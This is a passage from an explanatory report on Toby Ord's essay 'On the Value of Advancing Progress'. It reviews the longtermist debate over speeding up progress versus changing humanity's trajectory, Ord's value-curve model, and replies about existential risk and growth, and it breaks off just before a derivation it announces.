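# Toby Ord's "On the Value of Advancing Progress": faster progress versus changes of direction

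## Speed or direction: the debate before Ord's essay

Over the past two centuries, advances in science, technology and institutions have made most people's lives longer, richer and freer. In his short essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether it would be better still for progress to come sooner. He examines what he calls an advancement, a one-off shift in which everything humanity would have reached arrives earlier by the same amount of time, say a year. He concludes that its value depends on how humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, humanity trades a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at a later and probably better one. If progress brings about the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity just loses a year.

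That claim is about whether faster progress is good or bad. People often summarise the essay as making a different claim, that faster progress, even when it is good, matters little compared with a change in where civilisation is heading. This second claim is about twenty years older than the essay, and it grew out of a debate in which the two sides agreed on more than readers might expect.

### Counting the future in full

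Much of the debate takes place among longtermists, who hold, roughly, that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, introduction to *Essays on Longtermism*). The view starts from how much future there might be. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, his chapter in that collection, Ord notes that our species is about 300,000 years old, that a typical species lasts about a million years, and that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion more.

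This is why longtermists worry so much about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Most effects of what people do now fade, but an existential catastrophe could happen this century and deprive humanity of its entire future.

This debate assumes that a benefit doesn't count for less merely because it comes later. Economists routinely discount future money, often for good reasons, because money invested today earns interest and, if people are richer later, each extra dollar will do them less good. Pure time preference goes further and discounts a later benefit even if it does the recipient exactly as much good. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a benefit a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, so the far future counts for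 almost nothing. Ord sets the rate at zero. He cites experiments in which people cared little about timing when the benefit went to somebody else, and economists such as Frank Ramsey and Arthur Pigou, who also rejected this kind of discounting.

One might expect the advocates of growth to be the impatient party here. The best-known of them isn't.

### The case for growth

In *We need a new science of progress* (2019), the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen defined progress as the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advancement that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that no broad intellectual movement was trying to understand progress or speed it up, and proposed a field called "Progress Studies" to do both. The article mostly takes for granted that speeding progress up is worth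 doing. Cowen had made the moral argument for it in his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which he summarised in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019).

He starts from an old problem in ethics: almost any policy helps some people and hurts others, and it is hard to say how to weigh them. Cowen looks for a case where the weighing is easy and finds it in large differences of wealth. Practically everyone is better off in the Denmark of today than in the Denmark of 1930. If a much wealthier society is better for nearly everybody, then choices that lead there are good ones, and what leads there is sustained growth. (His "wealth" is broader than GDP. It makes allowance for leisure and for environmental sustainability, and he treats human rights as a limit on what anyone may do in the name of growth.)

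Because growth compounds, a country that grows two percentage points faster each year will, after 55.5 years, have three times the income it would otherwise have had (1.02^55.5 ≈ 3). Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point slower each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. He does not discount these gains for being in the future. He presents the book partly as a response to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had argued for a social discount rate of zero, and as an attempt to work out what follows if Parfit was right.

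Cowen counts the future much as longtermists do but still puts growth first, because he expects the future to be shorter than they do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he recalled having said that his argument needs a time horizon neither too short nor too long, because with a long enough one "you just care about safety". His own guess, made off the top of his head and half in jest, was that humanity had another 700 or 800 years. The Foresight Institute's summary of a talk on *Stubborn Attachments* records the same concession, that over extremely long timescales existential risk far outweighs growth. The priority of growth therefore depends on a forecast of how long humanity will last.

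### What a delay costs

The argument that a long horizon favours safety goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what may be the most extreme argument for speed. Stars are giving off unused energy that a technologically mature civilisation could use to support people living good lives, so the longer humanity takes to settle nearby space, the more of those lives are never lived.

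Bostrom put a number on this for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own:

- The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, and he assumed that advanced technology could draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each.
- A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, so the whole could run about 10^38 simulated human minds at a time.
- If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, which makes the loss roughly 10^29 lives for each second of delay.

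Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use his more cautious figure, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion (10^13) lives per second.

Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. The argument seems to favor speed, but galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could cause or prevent last years or decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years" because the true span is probably longer than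 a billion years.

Whether a second of delay means 10^29 lives lost or 10^13, the figure multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving a ratio of two lengths of time. The second step is therefore much more robust than the first. It depends only on the length of the future, so it holds even if a sceptic rejects the simulated minds and the supercluster. With Cowen's guess of 700 years in place of a billion, one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about seven years. Bad policy could plausibly set a country's growth back by that much, so at that scale speed and safety compete.

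Bostrom's conclusion also depends on the moral view that the lives of people who would otherwise never exist count. Someone who cares only about people already alive has a reason to hurry, because fast medical progress might let some of them live long enough to enjoy what comes later. Bostrom thought such a person would have to balance speed against safety, whereas a standard utilitarian should simply maximise safety.

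### Where civilisation is heading

Even if all this is right and safety matters more than speed, it doesn't follow that safety matters more than everything else. The philosopher Nick Beckstead objected to that inference. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), he sorted the good that people do into three kinds of benefit.

Proximate benefits are fairly predictable, short-run benefits, like curing a child's blindness. Speeding up development makes things that were coming anyway come sooner. Beckstead's example is the light bulb, which somebody else would have invented a little later if Thomas Edison hadn't. A trajectory change is a lasting change in where civilisation is heading, rather than how soon it gets there. His example is the US Constitution, which its framers could easily have written differently and which has been hard to change ever since. Preventing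 an existential catastrophe is the extreme case. A single act can bring more than one kind of benefit. For example, saving a child's life is a proximate benefit that may also make the child's country develop very slightly faster.

Some later writers use "trajectory change" only for improvements other than preventing an existential catastrophe. Beckstead's wider sense is more useful for comparing speed with direction, so this report uses that sense from here on.

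Using these three kinds, Beckstead argued that Bostrom's reasons, which he thought had "some plausibility", support ranking the reduction of existential risk above speeding up development and above proximate benefits. They don't support ranking it above other trajectory changes, such as better values or political institutions that persist for a very long time. Extinction would certainly be worse than a future one millionth less good than it might have been, but where effort does the most good also depends on how tractable each problem is and how many people are already working on it.

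Bostrom replied in an email that Beckstead printed below the post. He complained that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it says only "do what is best". His more substantive point was that permanent entrapment in some terrible state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and civilisations that avoid such traps may all drift towards the best possible state in the end. If they do, smaller trajectory changes make little difference in the long run, and existential risk is nearly all that matters. Beckstead agreed that whether surviving civilisations converge in this way was a key question. He argued that without high confidence that they do, the astronomical waste argument alone cannot justify confidence that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes. It is hard to see what evidence from history could settle the question.

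Their dispute was about which changes of direction matter most, and speed came near the bottom of the list on either view. *Speeding up development*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, records the resulting slogan that "where we end up" matters more than "how fast we get there". But the entry adds that faster growth might itself raise or lower existential risk, and that this side effect could easily outweigh all its other effects.

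### The plateau

Bostrom's comparison shows that safety is worth more than speed, but it still implies that speed is enormously valuable. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed that value in *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013), arguing that faster progress changes when humanity reaches its destination but not what that destination is. He gave his full reasoning in a second post.

Christiano challenged the inference that, because progress has gone together with better lives for centuries, contributing to progress must be very valuable. He accepted the historical record but explained it by two effects. Better technology today makes life better today, and it also helps people build better technology tomorrow. These effects account for the whole record, but they have implications for the distant future only if the second continues forever. He thought it could not, because progress must run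 into limits long before humanity ends.

A calculation by the economist Robin Hanson shows that economic growth must reach its limits soon on a cosmic timescale. An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Well before that point, growth slows to almost nothing and quality of life levels off. Faster progress beforehand doesn't make the people who live after that any better off. Christiano illustrated this by imagining the world of 1800 replaced with the world of 1900. Life between 1800 and 1900 would be much more pleasant, and afterwards all the same things would happen a hundred years sooner.

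Might a defender of growth reply that the prize is a permanent speed-up, a lasting increase in the pace of progress, and that this keeps paying? Over a short future it does. After 500 years at 3 percent, an economy is some 130 times as large as it would have been at 2 percent. A ceiling changes this. Suppose the economy can grow a millionfold and no further. It gets there in about 700 years at 2 percent and about 470 at 3 percent, so what the higher rate buys in the end is an arrival some 230 years early. That matters hugely to anyone alive in those centuries, and Christiano said as much: for people living in the next hundred years, perhaps even the next five hundred, he thought the ordinary case for progress was correct and a dominant consideration. He even thought society underrated it. (Ord later objected that an extra year on a very high plateau could still be worth a great deal.)

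Christiano also considered whether humanity's fate might depend on how far it had progressed by some critical date, but he doubted it. He argued that humans create nearly everything that could permanently ruin the future, so faster progress brings the dangers forward at almost the same rate as the means of coping with them. One reader objected that the timing of asteroids and supervolcanoes doesn't depend on human progress. Christiano put the combined chance of such events and contact with aliens below 0.01 percent a year. The reader answered that even that rate adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years.

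He concluded from this that the relative pace of different kinds of progress matters far more than the overall pace, whose long-run effect he described as modest but positive. By his own reasoning, though, that effect may not be positive. If the dangers arrive sooner along with everything else, and one of them eventually proves fatal, then humanity also ends a hundred years early.

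## Ord's model and the argument of the 2024 essay

The essay's mathematics comes from Ord's earlier chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which he put online in 2023. Greaves and colleagues published the chapter in print in *Essays on Longtermism* in September 2025. The essay is dated 29 June 2024, and the research organisation Forethought posted it two weeks later. The chapter compares several ways of changing the future and is mostly about how large their effects are. The essay works out the implications of one of the chapter's results, about whether an effect is good or bad.

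### The area under the curve

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time t, in years from now, and the height v(t) is instantaneous value, the value humanity is producing at that moment. For a classical utilitarian, this would be all the happiness in the world at that time minus all the suffering. Ord leaves open what counts as value, so someone else could include art or knowledge, or subtract for inequality. The curve ends at τ, the number of years humanity has left. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals the average height v̄ times the length, so V = v̄τ.

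A future can therefore be valuable because the curve is high or because it is long. Most of Ord's comparisons depend on whether the value of a change grows with the curve's height, its length, or both.

Nobody knows what the curve looks like, so Ord studies small, simple changes whose value depends on only a few numbers, such as the curve's height now and its height at the end.

### Moving the curve to the left

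An advancement shifts the curve to the left by a short time δt, so that at time t humanity has the value v(t + δt). To value this shift, Ord divides the area under the curve into three pieces. A is the first δt of the future, B is everything from there up to τ, and C is the slice that would have come just after τ if humanity had carried on.

Humanity gets A + B without the advancement, but the advancement makes it skip A and go straight to B. What comes after B depends on the end time.

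- If the end time is exogenous, the calendar date stays put and humanity has time left over, so it gets B and then C. The change in value is (B + C) − (A + B) = C − A. Thin slices are nearly rectangles, so this is about (v(τ) − v(0))δt.
- If the end time is endogenous, the end also comes δt sooner and humanity gets only B. The change is B − (A + B) = −A, or about −v(0)δt.

B cancels out in both cases, and it covers nearly all of the history still to come. Any golden ages or dark ages in that period therefore make no difference, so Ord can value an advancement without knowing the curve's shape.

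If the end time is exogenous, the value of an advancement depends on how the present compares with humanity's last moments. In the essay, Ord assumes these could be much better than today. But if humanity peaks and then declines for aeons as the stars burn out, its final year may be worse than this one, and an advancement would then be bad even though the end date is fixed. Ord points out in his chapter that the best advancement would be a temporary one, which lasts until humanity's peak and then wears off. Its value would be about (v(e) − v(0))δt, where e is the moment it wears off. After that, history runs as it would have anyway, so the value doesn't depend on whether the end time is exogenous or endogenous.

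### Other ways to change the future

A permanent speed-up compresses the curve horizontally by a factor γ. With γ = 1.01, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. If the end time is exogenous, humanity completes its default history early and spends the remaining time at roughly its final level. The speed-up is then good only if that final level is above the average. If the end time is endogenous, humanity passes through the same levels but spends less time at each.

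Ord also considers two changes to the height of the curve. A gain raises it by a fixed amount δv at every moment. Saving a species might be a gain, if a species that lasts twice as long is worth twice as much. An enhancement multiplies the height by a factor γ at every moment. Better values might do this if humanity locked them in.

Finally, humanity's chance of surviving the dangers of the near future might go up. If it rises from 80 to 81 percent, the expected value of the future grows by the same factor, γ = 81/80 = 1.0125. Mathematically, this is the same as an enhancement.

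The following comparison uses invented numbers, not Ord's. Suppose value rises in a straight line from 1 today to 10 in a hundred years, when humanity ends. The average is 5.5 and the total is 550. If the same line is stretched over a million years, value still starts at 1 and ends at 10.

| Change | Formula | 100-year future | Million-year future |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, exogenous end | (v(τ) − v(0))δt | +9 | +9 |
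| One-year advancement, endogenous end | −v(0)δt | about −1 | about −1 |
| 1% permanent speed-up, exogenous end | (v(τ) − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ | about +4.5 | about +45,000 |
| 1% permanent speed-up, endogenous end | −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ | about −5.4 | about −54,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 | δv τ | +10 | +100,000 |
| 1% enhancement | (γ − 1)v̄τ | +5.5 | +55,000 |
| Survival raised from 80% to 81% | (γ − 1)v̄τ | about +6.9 | about +69,000 |

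(The table leaves the near-term danger out of the other rows. Including it would shrink every row by the same fifth, so the comparisons stand.)

If the date of humanity's end stays fixed, advancing progress by a year is worth more over a hundred years than raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. Over a million years, it is worth less than one seven-thousandth as much. A longer future changes which interventions matter most, but it doesn't change any intervention's value from positive to negative.

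Ord also considers how much of each change people could bring about. He thinks that advancing everything by a year might take roughly the effort of everyone alive working for a year. If humanity's future lasts a million years and its value stays on a high plateau for most of that time, the one-year advance would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival. He guesses that the small field working on existential risk has already achieved an improvement of that size.

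In a comment on Ord's post about the chapter, the philosopher William MacAskill thought some advancements could be much bigger. For instance, preventing a collapse to pre-industrial technology might avert a delay of thousands of years. He still ranked this below preventing human-made existential catastrophes. He was also sceptical of permanent speed-ups, since any eventual limit to progress turns them into advancements. Ord largely agreed that they aren't a promising goal. He thought even the agricultural revolution was probably an advancement, because farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world and so would have happened anyway.

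The same doubt applies to enhancements. If people would eventually have adopted better values anyway, promoting those values now only makes that happen sooner. MacAskill replied that future people might not want to change their values, even for better ones. Ord answered that if the world permanently locked in a mistaken morality, he might call that an existential catastrophe. Bostrom had given Beckstead a similar reply ten years earlier. So part of this disagreement is about what counts as existential risk.

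In one kind of future, where value grows exponentially right up to the end, an advancement would also be an enhancement, because moving the curve to the left would multiply every height by the same factor. Ord doubts that value can grow like this for long, since a civilisation spreading through space gains new resources at a roughly cubic rate. MacAskill pointed out that even a tiny chance of endless exponential growth could dominate the expected value, though he said he hated this argument. Ord had no principled answer to it, but wasn't inclined to chase such outcomes.

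### The case for progress and its gap

Ord's essay needs only the first two rows of the table. It starts with the standard case for advancing progress, which can be pictured as a curve of quality of life over time. The curve has been rising, with ups and downs. If it were shifted a year to the left, people at almost every future date would be better off than they would have been, because the curve rises. Each generation would have better lives, so the argument doesn't depend on impatience.

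This argument overlooks that the curve has to end somewhere. Ord lists ways it might end and sorts them by whether progress would bring them closer. He calls those that progress would not bring closer exogenous, such as an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or the sun burning out. He calls those it would bring closer endogenous, and they include human-made catastrophes such as nuclear war, running out of resources too early, and a slow accumulation of bureaucracy or decadence. His simplest case is a technology like nuclear weapons, but more destructive and easier to get, which leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. If humanity advances by a year, it discovers that technology a year sooner and so goes extinct a year sooner.

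The sorting is debatable. Bureaucracy, for example, might build up as institutions age rather than as they develop, in which case it would depend on calendar time and belong on the other list. But the argument doesn't depend on every item being sorted correctly, only on both kinds of ending being plausible.

If the end is endogenous, the better years don't make up for the lost one. In the hundred-year example, each of the next 99 years is better by 0.09, which adds up to about 8.9, but the hundredth year, which would have been worth about 10, never happens. The net loss is about 1, the value of the year humanity skipped at the start. The same reasoning holds for a curve of any shape, because the new history is the old one with its beginning removed. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears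 one fewer good song overall.

The example also shows why the historical record can't establish whether faster progress is good. For 99 years, everyone could look back on steady improvement and correctly credit faster progress with part of it. Ord accepts that progress has made lives better on average, as historians of progress have shown in detail, but past improvement isn't evidence of whether progress is also bringing humanity's end closer. He concludes that any economic analysis of whether faster progress is good should include the question of what will eventually end humanity, which most people regard as esoteric.

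The end could be a global totalitarian regime, rather than extinction, that makes life permanently worse than it is today. The value of advancing progress would then depend on whether faster progress makes the regime take over sooner.

### Infinite futures and impatience

Ord thinks the problem went unnoticed mainly because economic models usually let progress run forever. If an endlessly rising curve is shifted to the left, every year improves and no year is lost. He finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme. The people of each year receive what would have gone to the people of the next, who are compensated from the year after, and this can continue because there is always another year. If humanity has a last year, however distant, there is eventually no later year to draw on. Slice C then covers the shortfall if the end is exogenous, but nothing covers it if the end is endogenous.

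Another difficulty is that, without discounting, an endless future can have infinite total value. Some economists have argued for discounting on that ground alone. Ord instead keeps τ finite and asks how each result changes as τ grows.

The essay assumes a zero discount rate, as one early reader suspected, and this affects the result. With pure time preference of 1 percent a year, the value of the endogenous advancement in the hundred-year example changes from about −1 to about +2. Humanity still loses a year of its history, but the rest arrives a year earlier and so counts for about 1 percent more, which outweighs the loss.

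Ord anticipated this and doesn't think it saves the case for progress, because it replaces the original argument, that progress makes people better off, with the claim that getting good things sooner is worth having fewer of them. He describes this trade as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

Most philosophers agree with Ord, but not all. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, argue that moral concern for future wellbeing should diminish over time, for reasons that include equality and the special duties people have to one another. Someone they persuade could accept the trade that troubles Ord, but couldn't describe it as a gain for humanity over its whole lifetime.

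People also discount future benefits for the chance that humanity won't be around to enjoy them. This discount concerns whether a benefit will happen, not when, and Ord accounts for it through the end time in his model.

Some long-term comparisons don't depend on the discount rate, as Ord showed in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024). Suppose a risky technology would multiply the quality of all future life by k, and humanity survives its development with probability s. Let V be the value of the future without the technology. If humanity doesn't survive, the future is worth nothing, so the gamble breaks even when skV = V, or s = 1/k. The discount rate changes V, but V cancels. The value of an advancement does depend on the discount rate, because an advancement changes when things happen, and discounting weights things by when they happen.

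### What Ord doesn't claim

Ord says he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad. He doesn't try to decide which kind of ending is more likely. He calls himself a natural optimist and would like someone to close the gap in the case for advancing progress. If nobody can, he suggests prioritizing particular kinds of progress instead.

Ord's question is about small shifts of the curve. He does not claim that humanity would do better to stand still, which would flatten it. In the hundred-year example, humanity would need 550 years at today's level of 1 to match what it achieves in 100 years of progress. Progress could therefore be far better than stasis even if it brings humanity's end much closer. Protecting progress from collapse could also be well worth doing, although an extra year of progress might still be a loss.

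The essay also sets aside the question of whether preventing existential catastrophe matters more than advancing progress. Ord kept that question separate when a reader brought up Christiano's posts. He replied that if quality of life levels off, that is a reason to think existential risk or some other trajectory change matters more than progress, but not a reason to think progress might do harm. If a year on the plateau is a billion times as valuable as a year now, and the end is exogenous (progress doesn't affect when it comes), then reaching the plateau a year early is worth about a billion of today's years. That is an enormous good, even if it is a small share of the total. A plateau can't make advancing progress harmful unless progress also brings the end forward.

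### What the result depends on

In the endogenous case, advancing progress changes total value by −v(0)δt, which is a loss only if the present is worth having. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human lives today, and that progress will end that suffering, should want to skip the present period. Ord accepts that this could be right but notes that it is not the usual argument for progress.

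Ord also assumes that each moment contributes its own value and that the total is the sum. This fits many views in population ethics, including the total view and the view that adds up the average wellbeing at each time, but not the view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. In the example, losing the first year raises the average over the years humanity still has from 5.5 to about 5.55, because that year was worse than most. Ord says the advancement lowers average quality as well as the total, but his average runs up to the original end date and so counts the missing year as zero. He grants that some theories of population ethics may escape the argument, so for anyone unsure which theory is right, the value of progress also depends on that question.

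A less obvious assumption is that a head start lasts. One commenter on the chapter doubted that anything people do now makes a measurable difference after a few centuries. Ord replied that if James Clerk Maxwell hadn't made his discoveries in electromagnetism, someone else would have made them later, and everything built on them would have come later too. He doubted that this effect would disappear until humanity had discovered practically everything. If humanity does get that far, and the date of its end doesn't depend on when it got there, the advancement is temporary in Ord's sense. It is then good as long as life at that point is better than life today.

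The model also simplifies by moving everything forward together, from science and population to moral norms, which no real policy does. It gives humanity a definite end date, though humanity actually faces some chance of ending in any given year. If moving forward a year means skipping that year's danger, an advancement can be good even when all the later dangers come sooner.

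## Replies: when is bringing progress forward good after all?

### A small chance of a fixed end

Nobody knows whether advancing progress would also bring forward humanity's end, so anyone deciding whether to do it has to weigh both possibilities. Let p be the chance that the end is exogenous, meaning that its date would stay the same. Humanity loses the present year either way, and with probability p it gains an extra year at the end. The expected change in value is therefore (p·v(τ) − v(0))δt, which is positive when p is greater than v(0)/v(τ). In an example from Ord's footnotes, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so an advancement breaks even at a 10 percent chance of an exogenous end. He calls this a promising way to save the expected value of progress.

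The blog essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* takes this further and argues that futures with exogenous ends hold most of the value. A civilisation that destroys itself probably hadn't spread far, since people scattered across many planets are hard to kill all at once. It probably governed itself badly, and it ended early. So if both kinds of ending are equally likely, most of the value at stake lies in futures where speed helps. The essay also raises the obvious objection that self-inflicted endings may be far more likely. If they are 15 times as likely, and exogenous futures are only 10 times as valuable, slowing down is the better bet.

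The essay compares the total value of each kind of future, which is the wrong comparison for Ord's question. If humanity is going to destroy itself, an advancement loses one present year, however good or bad the rest of that future is. The relevant comparison is between this year and the last year of a future with an exogenous end. At odds of 15 to 1 against such an end, its probability p is one sixteenth, so that last year has to be more than 16 times as good as this one for the advancement to be good in expectation. It might be billions of times as good if humanity has filled a galaxy by then, and even a tiny p would be enough. But if humanity is dwindling along with the last stars, that year might be worse than this one, in which case no p would be high enough.

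### A bad present, and a head start that fades

Ord accepts that if factory farming makes the present worse than nothing, losing a year of it is a gain. This is less clear if the date of humanity's end doesn't depend on progress, because humanity then swaps the present year for an extra final one, and the swap is a gain only if the final year is better. The reader who raised factory farming with Ord expected progress to have opposing effects on it, since larger and richer populations want more meat, while better alternatives and advocacy reduce the number of animals on farms.

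Another reader, Vasco Grilo, doubted that a head start lasts for more than a few centuries. Ord granted that the effects of health programmes may fade. But he argued, much as he had with the example of Maxwell, that quality of life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on how far civilisation has developed by then, which he calls its internal clock, and very little on the date.

History is noisier than that, but a third reader showed that the argument can survive a lot of noise. Suppose a number q measures how advanced humanity is. It moves partly at random, and the chance of extinction in any year depends only on the current q. Pick a somewhat higher level, q₁, and define three quantities:

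- W is the expected value of what happens before humanity reaches q₁.
- P is the probability that it gets there.
- F is the expected value of the future for a humanity that is already there.

The future from today is then worth W + P·F. If humanity jumped straight to q₁, the future would be worth F, so the jump changes expected value by (1 − P)F − W. The reader reasoned that if humanity is almost sure to reach q₁ anyway, P is close to 1, so the first term nearly vanishes and the loss of W remains. Later accidents don't change this, because they are just as likely after an early arrival as after a late one.

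Grilo objected that the argument used no data and that no real policy produces a sudden jump. The reader answered that a gradual speed-up still loses some of W, though less than a sudden jump would. A better reason for doubt is that the timing of some events doesn't depend on human progress. For example, as the universe expands, some stars move permanently out of reach, so a humanity that develops sooner can get to more of them. Ord agreed that events like this could be very important.

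### Progress as protection

Some defenders of progress argue instead that it prevents or postpones humanity's end. Technology might protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, for instance. Ord would be delighted if this worked, but he points out that there is little natural risk to remove. The fossil record suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century, and progress seems to be adding larger risks.

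One commenter set out the argument that societies may be unable to stand still. A society that stops advancing begins to decline within decades or centuries, because its institutions decay or its population shrinks, and decline makes it more vulnerable to natural disasters and its own wars. So humanity has to keep advancing, at least until it reaches a condition that is stable without further progress. The commenter wasn't convinced overall, and noted that the argument only makes undirected progress better than none, which Ord's essay doesn't dispute.

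Ord discusses the argument that the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3 to 5 percent a year. He finds it plausible, but it would make faster growth good at 2 percent and possibly bad at 5, so it doesn't support faster growth in general. It also doesn't settle whether progress brings humanity's end closer. If progress does, the argument shows at most that humanity must shorten its future to avoid collapse.

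### Cutting a slice out of the danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) gives a more precise reply. It models the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that humanity's future ends, given that it has lasted until then. The paper begins with state risk, which accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition. Here the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, A. Knowing how to engineer viruses raises the hazard, and knowing how to make vaccines quickly lowers it.

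The total area under the hazard curve, X, determines the probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making, which is e^(−X). Since humanity spends less time at each level when technology advances faster, they rewrite X as a sum over levels instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances when it is at level A. Suppose a stretch of development takes ten years and carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, which adds about 2 percent to total risk. At double the speed, it takes five years and adds 1 percent, and everything after it goes on as before. If humanity skips the stretch, that removes a section of the hazard curve, just as Ord's advancement removes a section of the value curve.

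So faster progress can make next year more dangerous and still improve humanity's chances over the long run, but only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration wouldn't change that, though a permanent one might, by making X finite.

Stagnation, on the other hand, is fatal, because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

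### Can wealth buy safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. They imagine a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, while new technology makes the world richer and, without safety measures, more dangerous. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner accepts the danger and the hazard rises. Once society is rich, extra consumption adds little and a catastrophe would destroy much more, so the planner gives up consumption for safety and the hazard falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

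Faster growth helps here because it gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner and because the prospect of a richer future makes the planner more careful now. Both effects hold even if the planner discounts the future heavily.

The size of this wealth effect depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. The planner spends enough on safety to give humanity any chance of lasting only when γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses γ = 1.5, which they consider a central estimate, and a present hazard of about 0.1 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65 percent chance of permanently surviving its own technology. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance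 by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the date of the peak partly for clear illustration, so I would not read these numbers as a forecast.

An early version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, tied risk to consumption. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports his objection that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology rather than consumption. The 2024 version ties risk to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection.

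Carl Shulman raised an objection that is harder to answer in the forum discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and they can be just as afraid when they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that bad policy, or an acceleration that leaves safety measures behind, can weaken or reverse their result. But they argue that slowing down reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. An arms race that continues however rich the rivals become looks like such a failure.

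### When the danger lies in the step

State risk, which accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a dangerous state, is almost by definition a reason to move faster, but transition risk, which humanity incurs by taking a step such as developing a new technology, may not be. Gan (2026) explains the difference with AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A model already in use poses a danger every month until it is withdrawn. The danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, depends on how far the developer advances, not how fast. Slowing down therefore prolongs exposure to the existing model without reducing the danger of the next one.

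Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both cases by making the yearly hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of development and ζ measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. The time humanity spends on a given stretch of development is proportional to 1/Ȧ. Leaving policy aside, the total risk of the stretch is therefore proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Total risk of the same stretch at double speed |
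|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | half as much |
| 0.5 | about 0.7 times as much |
| 1 | the same |
| 2 | twice as much |

The case ζ = 1 corresponds to what the economist Charles Jones calls "Russian roulette". Each new technology is a pull of the trigger, and ten pulls are as dangerous in a day as in a year. Speed therefore doesn't change the total risk, but stopping reduces it by avoiding all later pulls. This makes stagnation the safest path here, even though it is fatal under state risk.

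*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) suggests that ζ might be greater than 1 because people need time to prepare laws, vaccines and safety research, and a technology that spreads slowly gives them more of it. If this work takes a fixed number of years however fast technology advances, each step is more dangerous when it comes sooner after the last.

Policy can raise the threshold, because a higher hazard makes safety spending more worthwhile. Once the planner is paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds when people give up consumption. With the simulation's β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. This generous threshold relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than measures like protective equipment, which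 each laboratory must buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of the model is not a thorough study.

Humanity presumably faces both state risk and transition risk, so there may be a safest speed. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This is because the safest rate can be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately risky, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the revision quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM.

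For example, suppose ζ = 2 for the transition risk, and a stretch of development at today's speed carries four units of state risk and one of transition risk. Doubling the speed halves the state risk to two and doubles the transition risk to two, so the total falls from five to four. Any further increase in speed would raise the total.

### Skipping a year and skipping its danger

A reader asked Ord how his result fits with theirs. He replied that they study the effect of growth on existential risk, an effect that his argument deliberately leaves out. A short derivation, which comes from neither paper, can put that effect back in.

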